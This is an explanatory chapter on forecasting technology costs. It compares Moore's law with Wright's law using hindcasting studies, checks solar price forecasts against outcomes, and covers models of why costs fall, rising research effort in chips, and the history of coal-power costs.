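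The totals depend heavily on what is counted. Television carried 93–95% of all the bits that people communicated, so sending information grew by several per cent a year if broadcasting is included and by 28% if it isn't. The widely quoted 58% annual growth in computing covers personal computers, phones, servers, games consoles and similar machines, which made up only 3% of the world's computing capacity in 2007, down from 41% in 1986. Most of the rest was in graphics chips, which were then used almost entirely to draw images on screens. Hilbert and López also counted only the three most prominent types of special-purpose chip, so their inventory of these chips is incomplete.

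Kevin Kelly noted on his blog, The Technium, that growth of 58% a year means doubling about every 18 months, which he called roughly the rate of Moore's law. The match is a coincidence, because the 58% also reflects how many machines people bought and how long they kept them.

Growth of 61% a year in general-purpose computing capacity also fits poorly with the data on cost. Nordhaus's rates imply that computing per dollar almost doubled every year over roughly the same two decades. Together, these rates would mean that spending on general-purpose machines shrank by about 18% a year while personal computers and mobile phones spread across the world. The two series probably measure speed differently, since Nordhaus relied on benchmarks for this period and Hilbert and López counted instructions. Growth rates from different studies of computing are therefore hard to compare.

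Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* lists later chapters that extend the storage and communication series to 2014. The world's storage capacity reached 4.6 zettabytes (4.6 trillion gigabytes) that year, which raises average growth since 1986 from 25% to 31% a year. Growth from about 300 exabytes in 2007 to 4.6 zettabytes in 2014 works out to nearly 50% a year, about twice the earlier rate. This faster growth came when the price of a gigabyte on a hard drive had stopped falling, so the extra capacity must have come largely from higher spending or from other kinds of storage.

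### Several trends with a family resemblance

Storing, sending and processing information have not followed one trend. They have grown at different rates, and those rates have changed at different times. Wireless data rates took off around 1979, clock speeds stalled in 2004, and growth in the world's storage capacity sped up after 2007. Each change had its own cause, and none obviously spread to the other functions.

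Many technologies that don't handle information also improve exponentially. Magee counts more than 40 long-term cases, in many kinds of technology, that improved by roughly 1% to 45% a year. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line over time in all 28 technologies they examined. Magee uses his cases to argue against the theory that Moore's law came true because the industry planned by it, since the other technologies improved exponentially without anyone having issued a forecast for them. This is a good argument that exponential improvement doesn't depend on such planning, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of improvement, because an industry that plans together might still improve faster.

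One technology can take over from another when both perform the same function. A transistor could replace a vacuum tube because both switch a current, and an optical cable could replace a copper one because both carry a signal. Telecom Review Americas extends the idea across functions, arguing that networks and cloud computing continue the curve as progress in chips slows. But a faster network doesn't do a chip's arithmetic. It can produce savings by helping a customer reach a cheaper or less busy machine elsewhere, though those savings run out once the machines are well used.

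The three trends aren't independent, though. Modern fibre links need fast chips to decode their signals, and people buy bigger disks largely because they have faster computers to fill them. A lasting slowdown in chips would probably slow progress in storage and transmission after a delay. A forecaster who treats the three as independent, and expects faster progress in one to offset slower progress in another, is likely to be overconfident.

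## Moore's law and Wright's law tested on many industries

Many technologies have followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but a good fit to past data doesn't show how well the line would have predicted later points. Hindcasting tests this by forecasting the later years of a record using only the earlier ones and measuring the error. Since the early 2010s, a group of researchers that began at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and now works mainly at Oxford has run such tests on dozens of products, including transistors, beer, plastics and solar panels.

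### The rival formulas

Wright's law is older than Moore's. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a factory's total output grows. Later writers tied cost to other quantities. In the table, y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, q is the number of units made in a year, and x is the total number made to date. The other letters are constants estimated from data.

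| Law | Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Moore's law | y = B × e^(−mt) | Time |
| Wright's law | y = B × x^(−w) | Cumulative production |
| Goddard's law | y = B × q^(−s) | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | y = B × q^(−s) × (x − q)^(−w) | Annual production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | y = B × e^(−mt) × x^(−w) | Time and cumulative production |

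Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by 20% when the exponent w is 0.32.

The laws differ most when production stops growing. If a company has made a million units and goes on making 200,000 a year, its cost per unit stops falling under Goddard's law, because annual production is constant. Under Wright's law the cost keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because cumulative production takes five years to double and then ten years to double again. Under the generalized Moore's law the cost falls as fast as before.

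The two laws also have different implications for governments that want to make a product cheaper. If Wright's law holds because production itself lowers cost, a government can make the product cheaper sooner by buying more of it. Under the generalized Moore's law, cost falls with time regardless of how much is produced, so buying more would not speed up the decline.

### A contest over 62 technologies

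*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first statistically rigorous comparison of these laws. It used 62 records of cost and production, each covering 10 to 39 years, from chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other industries. The researchers included every record they could find that had at least ten years of unbroken data and a unit whose function stayed the same.

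For each year in a record, they fitted every law to the data available by then and forecast all the later years. They scored each forecast by its logarithmic error:

error = log(actual cost) − log(forecast cost)

On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of twice the true cost is as large an error as a forecast of half the true cost. The scale also makes errors for cheap and expensive products comparable.

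The procedure produced 37,745 errors, which grew with the forecasting horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the year it is for. Nagy and colleagues found that a simple line described this growth well:

√|error| = a + b × horizon

For every law compared, the starting error a was between 0.16 and 0.19, and the slope b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With mid-range values of 0.17 and 0.025, and logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast is wrong by about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

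Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by the generalized Moore's law. Moore's law did worse mainly at long horizons, where the difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Goddard's law did worst at short horizons, which suggests that past production helps predict costs in ways that this year's production alone does not. The formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worst at long horizons, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise in the data. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's combined law from the comparison because it fitted the known years well but made large and erratic errors on the hidden ones, the usual sign of over-fitting.

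Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The costs of beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Wright's law also used more information. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so forecasting the cost in a given year also requires forecasting how much firms will have made by then. The generalized Moore's law needs only a date, so its close second place is a good result, and it is more convenient for most practical forecasts.

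### Why the two laws nearly tie

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained the near-tie in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially:

y = B × e^(−mt)

x = A × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/A) ÷ g. Putting this into the first gives

y = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate m while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. Moore's law and Wright's law then describe the same history and can't be told apart. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their records, and that the measured exponents were close to m/g.

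Suppose a product's cost falls by 30% a year while its production grows by 50% a year. Then m = −ln(0.7) = 0.357 and g = ln(1.5) = 0.405, so w = m/g is about 0.88. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 46%, since 2^(−0.88) is about 0.54.

If production growth then drops to 10% a year, Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall by 30% a year. Wright's law predicts that the fall will slow to 8% a year, but only gradually, because cumulative production keeps growing faster than annual production for many years.

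| Year after the slowdown | Growth in cumulative production | Fall in cost, Wright's law | Fall in cost, Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 24% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 30% |
| Eventually | 10% | 8% | 30% |

Over the ten years, cost falls 35-fold under Moore's law and only 5.4-fold under Wright's.

Sahal's result also explains why Nordhaus's law did so badly. While production in the example grows by 50% a year, it is impossible to separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of production using the data alone. Time alone (a yearly rate of 0.357) fits perfectly, as does production alone (an exponent of 0.88), and so does an exponent of 2 combined with a time trend that raises cost by 57% a year. The last combination is absurd, but noise in a short record can easily make it the best fit. When production growth then drops to 10%, that combination predicts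 that cost will rise by 30% a year.

### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all of a technology's past prices and extended it. Their forecasts therefore started from the line, even when the latest price was above or below it. Solar power had become more expensive in the years before their data ended in 2009, so they forecast a sudden drop for the next year.

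Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price instead. They described cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is a different random number each year, and its typical size, K, measures how erratic the technology's price is. If a shortage of materials raises the price this year, a forecaster who uses a fixed trend line expects the whole increase to disappear next year. In a random walk the increase stays, and later changes start from the new price.

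Shocks therefore accumulate, and the error grows with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from N past yearly changes, which adds a second source of error. If N is reasonably large, the expected squared error at a horizon of h years is about

K² × (h + h²/N)

The first term inside the brackets comes from new shocks and the second from misjudging the drift. At a horizon of 20 years, new shocks contribute 20. Misjudging the drift contributes 80 if the forecaster has five yearly changes of data, and 10 if the forecaster has forty.

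Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. The reason seems to be that years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9 at longer horizons. With the correction, rescaled errors from all the technologies and horizons fitted a single bell-shaped distribution, so a forecaster can state in advance how much to trust a forecast.

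Solar modules, the panels themselves without installation, illustrate the method. They cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 a year, a K of 0.15 and 33 past yearly changes. For 2025, twelve years later, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or 25 cents in 2013 dollars. The expected squared error is

1.9 × 0.15² × (12 + 12²/33) = 0.70

The forecast's standard deviation is 0.84 on a natural logarithmic scale. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying 25 cents by about 5. This gives a forecast between 5 cents and about $1.30. By the same method, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

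Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The next table applies the formula to ten-year forecasts for solar modules and transistors, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and K for each.

| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.10 | −0.50 |
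| K | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Central forecast after ten years | 2.7-fold cheaper | 148-fold cheaper |
| 95% range | From 1.6 times the price to 12-fold cheaper | 15-fold to 1,500-fold cheaper |
| The same range as a delay or advance | 15 years either way | 4.6 years either way |

The last row gives the width of the range divided by the drift. Forecasts of the price in a given year are much worse for transistors than for solar modules, but forecasts of when the price will reach a given level are much better. Someone asking when a quantity of computing will become affordable can therefore expect a more useful answer than someone asking what it will cost in 2036.

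Progress tended to be slightly slower than the method's forecasts for more than about 11 years ahead, although few records are long enough to test this.

### Both laws with the same treatment

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put Wright's law into the same form so that they could compare the two laws directly. They made each year's change in cost depend on that year's growth in cumulative production:

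change in ln(cost) = −w × change in ln(cumulative production) + shock

They then forecast costs for 51 technologies with both laws, using six years of data for each forecast and the actual later production for Wright's law. Wright's law did only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to compare. When the forecast from one law was too high, the forecast from the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

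The estimates for individual products show how closely Sahal's result holds. The "predicted w" column gives the logarithmic rate of cost decline divided by the logarithmic rate of production growth. The next column gives the exponent that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Predicted w | Measured w | Fall in cost per doubling |
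|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 24% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 11% |

Polystyrene fits worst because its production fluctuated a lot, and Moore's law and Wright's law can give different predictions when that happens.

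Such swings are rarely large enough to matter, because cumulative production adds up many years and so smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing:

variance of growth in cumulative production = variance of growth in annual production × tanh(g/2)

Here g is the average growth rate of production and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When g is small, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2, so if production grows by about 10% a year, it is 0.05. Yearly swings of 10 percentage points in the growth of production then produce swings of about 2 points in the growth of cumulative production. Cumulative production therefore grows so steadily that its effect on cost is almost indistinguishable from the effect of time.

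A Wright's law exponent can be misleading when production hardly grows. For milk, the measured exponent w of 2.6 implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, but the cumulative total was growing by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling takes about a century. The exponent also depends on a guess about how much milk farmers had produced before the record began.

Other researchers have come down more firmly on the side of one law or the other. Alberth (2008) found that Wright's law performed far better than a time trend. Magee and others found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where the yearly number of patents, their measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. That favours Moore's law, although they counted patents rather than units produced.

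### A wartime test

Telling the two laws apart requires an industry whose production did not grow smoothly and did not respond to price. When lower prices bring more buyers, falling costs could be a cause of higher production as well as a result of it. American weapons factories in the Second World War meet both conditions fairly well. Orders rose enormously, levelled off and then fell, and they depended mostly on the fighting.

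Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly records of labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with unit costs for more than 500 military products. One record follows an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling even as production dropped, which counts against Goddard's law. The hours fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

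Across the three datasets, about half of the fall in cost was associated with production experience and half with time. The study in effect estimated Nordhaus's combined law, which was possible because wartime output did not move in step with time.

If the same even split applied to the hypothetical product above, its time trend would be 0.178 a year and its exponent 0.44. Once growth in cumulative production had dropped to 10%, its cost would fall by about 20% a year, roughly midway between the 8% predicted by Wright's law and the 30% predicted by Moore's. But the effect of experience varied greatly among the military products, and experience may affect costs differently in a single wartime factory than in a worldwide industry over decades. The even split is therefore a reasonable default, though evidence about the particular product is better.

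### A shared shape and very different speeds

The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied follow the same general form of trend but improve at very different rates. Five got cheaper by 30% or more a year: DNA sequencing (57%), hard disks (44%), transistors (39%), DRAM memory chips (36%) and laser diodes (30%). The other 48 got cheaper by between 1% and 11% a year. These results support the generalized Moore's law and rule out a single rate for all industries. Success in forecasting the cost of polyester or sodium is therefore little help in predicting how fast a new technology will improve before it has a record of its own.

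The rules for choosing records probably make all the laws look more accurate than they are. A technology had to have a price, a market and a constant unit for ten unbroken years, which excludes products that failed early or changed beyond recognition. In Nagy and colleagues' data, production rarely fell much, so there were few chances for the predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law to differ.

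Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, because these weren't clearly improving. That suits a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the full record, including the years being forecast, which a real forecaster can't see. The price of coal, for example, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any lasting trend, and a forecaster could have mistaken some of those swings for progress. The estimated errors are therefore too small for anyone who doesn't yet know whether a technology will keep improving.

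The 53 technologies are less varied than they seem. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those records end just before the oil crisis of 1973 raised the price of the industry's raw materials, so they can't show whether the trends continued afterwards. The main results hardly changed when Farmer and Lafond left out parts of their data.

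The rate of improvement under either law can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper on the cost of reaching orbit, finds that launch costs follow Wright's law almost perfectly, but that they began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative output around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the rate won't change again.

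### How the solar forecasts turned out

Solar power is the best test of these methods, because the researchers published forecasts and enough years have passed to judge them. By the end of 2025 modules cost about 9 cents per watt, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*. That is roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars, just over a quarter of the central forecast of 25 cents but still just inside the 95% range. Under the formula, a price that low or lower had a probability of about 6%. Without the correction for shocks that come in runs, the actual price would have fallen just outside the range.

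Part of the gap may be temporary. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, attributes the steep fall in 2024 partly to overcapacity, and prices rose by about 9% in 2025 after the Chinese government intervened in the market. The data also come from different sources. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three to cover 1975 to 2024, and its recent figures are for modules sold in Europe.

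Solar modules became far cheaper than forecast, but solar electricity cost more than forecast. Nagy and colleagues had predicted that power from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with a range for 2030 of 0.4 to 11 cents. This implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They noted that large plants typically cost about two-thirds as much as household systems, which lowers the forecast to about 2.3 cents. The actual average in 2025 was 4.4 cents, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. After adjusting for inflation since 2009, that is about 3 cents, or about 30% above the central forecast. Solar plants also require land, wiring and labour, and Farmer and Lafond had pointed out that such costs were falling more slowly than module prices.

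Both forecasts compare well with expert judgement at the time. pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023) reports on a study of almost 3,000 forecasts of solar module prices for 2010 to 2020. The third row of the table shows the long-run trend that Farmer and Lafond measured, which has a slight advantage because their data run to 2013.

| | Yearly fall in price | Price after ten years, as a share of the starting price |
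|---|---|---|
| Average of the forecasts | 2.6% | 77% |
| Most ambitious forecasters | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend | 9.5% | 37% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

The trend's forecast for solar was too cautious, but it was much closer than even the boldest forecasters' predictions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues (2021) also found that forecasts based on Wright's law had beaten expert judgement for energy technologies. People check the solar forecasts so often partly because solar did unusually well, so a fair verdict would need the same comparison for technologies that disappointed.

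Solar panels may now offer a better test of the two laws, because shipments in 2025 were about 706 gigawatts, close to the 2024 figure, after decades of rapid growth. If cumulative production had been growing at its historical 37% a year and shipments then stayed level for ten years, Wright's law, with the exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues measured, predicts that the yearly fall in price would shrink from about 9% to 3%, and that the price would fall 39% in total. Moore's law, with their time trend, predicts a fall of 11% a year throughout, or 70% in total.

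To use Wright's law in such a period, a forecaster needs a good estimate of future production. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) provide one by fitting S-curves to the spread of a technology. Their central forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead with the technology at only 5% of its eventual level. An error of that size in cumulative production would matter fairly little for solar. With an exponent of 0.38, doubling the production estimate lowers the forecast price by 23%, and halving it raises the price by 30%.

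## Why costs fall, and why at such different rates

If solar panels got cheaper because factories learned by making them, the price decline should slow while shipments stay level, but if laboratories found better materials, the decline may continue. A trend line fits both explanations equally well. The economist Kenneth Arrow complained in 1962 that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" (quoted by Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*) and give governments nothing to act on.

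### Practice, volume and size

Arrow's preferred explanation was learning by doing. Theodore Wright had found that the labour needed for the Nth airframe of a given model is proportional to N^(−1/3), so the eighth takes half as much labour as the first and the thousandth a tenth as much. Arrow took this as evidence that people learn by working, but as Geanakoplos explains, he also concluded that they learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones.

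Psychologists have found the same kind of curve in individuals who practise rolling cigars or reading upside-down text. The effect of practice is harder to isolate in factories, because other things change while workers practise. Lafond and colleagues review several disputes about this in their study of wartime production. One concerns the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Rapping (1965) credited the fall in labour per ship to learning, but Thompson (2001), with better data on equipment, found that most of the fall came from extra machinery. At Boeing's Seattle bomber plant, Mishina (1999) found that productivity stopped rising when the plant cut output, although workers were still gaining experience.

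Economies of scale are a separate cause of falling costs. If a chip costs $500 million to design, the design adds $500 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million and $50 in a run of ten million. This saving disappears if volume drops, whereas a factory that has learned a better method can keep using it.

Changing a product's size can also lower its cost. Doubling every dimension of a storage tank takes four times as much wall material and gives eight times the volume, so a larger tank costs less per litre. Transistors benefit from shrinking instead, and Farmer and Lafond cite Funk (2013), who explains Moore's law this way. The gain comes from geometry, so it doesn't require a long production history. Funk and Magee (2014) also found substantial progress before technologies went on sale, when there was little production to learn from.

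Much of what looks like learning could be the result of research. In a study of a large chemicals producer, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that cost followed production most closely for products with their own research projects. Companies have more reason to improve a process they expect to use a lot, so cumulative production would predict cost quite well even without any learning on the factory floor.

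### Why some products are easier to improve

None of these causes explains why transistors got cheaper by 39% a year and beer by 4%. One explanation, from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), is that a change to one part of a product often forces changes to others.

Their model treats a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. A component can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. The belt may require a different loading dock and a different packing table. An attempt at improvement goes as follows:

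1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that a change to it would affect, including itself. Call the number of these d.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Suppose that a new version of any component is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $1,000, and that every component now costs $100. If the components are independent (d = 1), a new version is cheaper one time in ten. If each change affects three components (d = 3), their new costs have to add up to less than $300 for the change to save money, which happens about once in 222 attempts.

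| Components that change together (d) | Chance of success at $100 each | Chance of success at $50 each | Fall in cost when total attempts double | Rise in total attempts for a 10-fold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 29% | 100-fold |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 | 21% | 1,000-fold |

Halving the cost of every component divides the chance of success by 2^d. A success still removes about the same fraction of the cost, so each halving takes 2^d times as many attempts as the one before. In the long run this gives

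cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are, and it equals 1 in the example. The formula doesn't include the number of components, so a product with thousands of parts can improve quickly if the parts are nearly independent. When γd is 3, the exponent is the same as in Wright's rule for airframes.

In real products some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, and in the long run the easiest of these redesigns determines how fast its cost falls. The component that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the total cost. If there is only one such bottleneck, the total cost stays flat for long periods and drops sharply when engineers find an improvement. If several components are equally slow to improve, the total cost falls more smoothly because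 the drops come at different times.

Cost in the model depends on the number of attempts, so the model can produce either of the rival laws. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, cost follows Wright's law. If they grow by a constant percentage each year, it follows the generalized Moore's law. With attempts growing by 40% a year and γ equal to 1, cost falls by 29% a year when d is 1 and by 11% when d is 3. If the number of attempts per year stays constant, even a simple product improves more and more slowly.

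The model leaves out the fact that real engineers don't search at random and can redesign a product so that its parts interact less. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that such models ignore the exchange of ideas between science and technology. Basnet and Magee's *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017) uses a version in which useful ideas accumulate at the same exponential rate for every technology, while interactions and the effects of size determine how much each technology gains from those ideas. Every technology then improves exponentially, but at its own rate.

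One study tested whether interactions between parts slow improvement, using 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. Mapping a product's interactions usually means interviewing its engineers, and the researchers could find only one suitable map for a technology with a known rate of improvement. So they read 60 patents, picked out words that tended to signal interactions, and counted six of these words in the patents for each technology. The improvement rate had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. This is weak support for the theory that interactions slow improvement. Word counts are a crude measure, and inventors in a field that is slow for some other reason might also write more about its problems.

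Chips seem to have had the advantage that their parts interact little. Basnet and Magee cite Daniel Whitney's argument that chips process information using very little power, so designers can isolate each circuit from its neighbours. An engine has to transfer power efficiently from one part to the next, so its parts must be matched to each other, and its side effects grow with the power it handles. Chips have lost some of this advantage since heat began to limit them, because when one block of circuits runs hotter, the others can give off less heat. More interaction should mean slower improvement, and progress in processors slowed at about that time.

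### Whether production itself lowers cost

The disagreement about learning matters most to governments that subsidize a new product to make it cheaper. Nordhaus warned that the usual statistics exaggerate what they can expect. Lafond and colleagues set out his argument in two equations:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

yearly sales = D₀ × cost^(−ε) × e^(gt)

Z is cumulative production and b is the true learning exponent. Cost also falls at a rate a for reasons unrelated to the product's own history, such as better machine tools from another industry. Sales grow at a rate g anyway, and ε measures how much more people buy when the price drops. If sales and cumulative production grow exponentially, a regression of cost on cumulative production alone finds the exponent

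(a + b × g) ÷ (a × ε + g)

This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose there is no learning, so b is 0, and cost falls by 5% a year on its own. Sales grow by 5% a year, plus 1% for every 1% fall in price. The regression then gives an exponent of 0.5, which looks like a 29% fall in cost for each doubling of production. But a government that paid to double production would not make cost fall any faster.

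Adding a time trend to the regression usually gives unstable estimates when production has grown smoothly. When Nordhaus added one, some of his learning estimates changed by more than a factor of ten.

The American wartime records mostly avoid these problems, provided that price had little influence on orders. The contract rules support this assumption. In 1940 they listed 12 criteria, including price, but in March 1942 the War Production Board replaced these with fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Factories ran close to capacity, so the government couldn't simply move its orders to the cheapest one. Price probably still had some influence, for example when two aircraft could do the same job, but much less than in an ordinary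 market.

The wartime study estimated the effects of time and experience in three sets of data.

| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.4% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

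Experience accounts for the rest of each fall in cost. In regressions that included time and experience, monthly output had almost no effect on cost. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, at least for short-run changes in volume.

The labour records give the strongest support for learning, because the effect of experience remains when each product has its own time trend. The effect disappears from the contract prices with the same change, although those estimates are imprecise. Nobody knows exactly how many units firms had made before the records began, which also weakens the evidence. Lafond and colleagues tried many assumptions about this earlier output and found that time's share of the fall in costs stays below about 70% unless the assumptions become implausible.

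So a large order probably makes a product cheaper sooner, though by less than Wright's law alone predicts. The study can't separate the effect of practice from that of research or new machinery that came with higher output. Its results also may not apply to chips, because wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas chipmakers get much of their progress by replacing one design with the next.

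### The growing effort behind chip progress

Research effort is easier to measure for chips than for most products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number is R&D spending converted into researchers rather than a headcount, because the money also pays for equipment and materials. Their framework is one equation:

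growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by about 7% a year. Density doubled roughly 21 times over that period, and each doubling took on average about 14% more effort than the last.

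If effort had stopped growing, density would still have risen, but each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before, assuming the same relation held.

| Years after effort stops growing | Time to double | Total gain in density | Gain at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 81-fold | 1,024-fold |

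This slowdown has the same mathematical form as in the model of interacting components, where a constant number of attempts per year also brings shrinking percentage gains. The relation may already have worsened. Imec's roadmap implies that logic density will double only about every seven years between 2026 and 2038, slower than the rate in the table after two decades of constant effort.

AI tools for chip design could supply some of the missing effort. If the historical relation holds, keeping to a two-year doubling for ten years takes about twice the research effort, so tools that doubled each researcher's output would be enough for a decade. This calculation is optimistic because chip research also involves building and testing new manufacturing processes, which software may speed up much less.

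Some economists object to the way Bloom and colleagues frame the question. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that, with chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first did. An OECD chapter similarly notes that researchers need not expect constant effort to produce exponential growth. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect forecasts, because anyone who extends an exponential trend in density is still assuming that research effort will keep growing.

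Other critics dispute the finding for the economy as a whole. In a 2025 paper described in Asterisk, Teresa Fort and colleagues measured ideas by patents instead of by growth. The average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was 50% higher than in 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of R&D. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms still produce ideas but that these ideas contribute less to growth.

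This doesn't improve the forecast for chips. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, another 2025 paper on the critics' side, accepts that some narrow fields get "fished out" and uses the number of transistors on a processor as its example (quoted in himaginary, 2025, *研究開発の収益の上昇*). So both sides agree that progress in chips has become harder.

### Coal and nuclear power

Some technologies have not become steadily cheaper at all. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its parts:

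cost of electricity = running costs + (price of coal + transport) ÷ (energy in coal × plant efficiency) + cost of the plant per unit of output

The cost of building a coal-fired power plant fell from 1902 to 1970, much as costs fell for other technologies. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and the average reached 32–34% by the 1960s. Then construction costs rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and efficiency stopped improving. The designs in use have a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 46%, and a plant that reached it would burn only 28% less coal than an average one for the same amount of electricity.

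The price of coal fluctuates without a lasting trend, and the cost of electricity from coal can't fall below what the fuel costs at the time. If a unit of electricity costs 6 cents and fuel accounts for 3 of them, halving all the other costs lowers the total to 4.5 cents, and eliminating them would still leave it at 3 cents.

The study explains the lack of a trend by treating coal as a traded commodity, whose price should follow a random walk because traders could otherwise make easy profits. This argument explains the absence of predictable price rises better than the absence of predictable falls. If everyone expected coal to be more expensive next year, traders would buy it now and store it, but nobody can bring forward next year's cheaper coal. The price of memory chips fell predictably for decades even though companies traded them too. A more likely reason for the lack of a trend in coal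 prices is that mining equipment improved while miners used up the easiest deposits, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A coal-fired power station needs a certain amount of coal for each unit of electricity, and physics allows only a modest reduction, so the price of coal sets a floor on the cost of electricity. Chips have had no such floor for most of their history, because a transistor needs no particular amount of silicon. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors and spread the cost of each wafer over more of them. As shrinking slows, the cost of processing the wafer begins to set a floor on the cost of each transistor.

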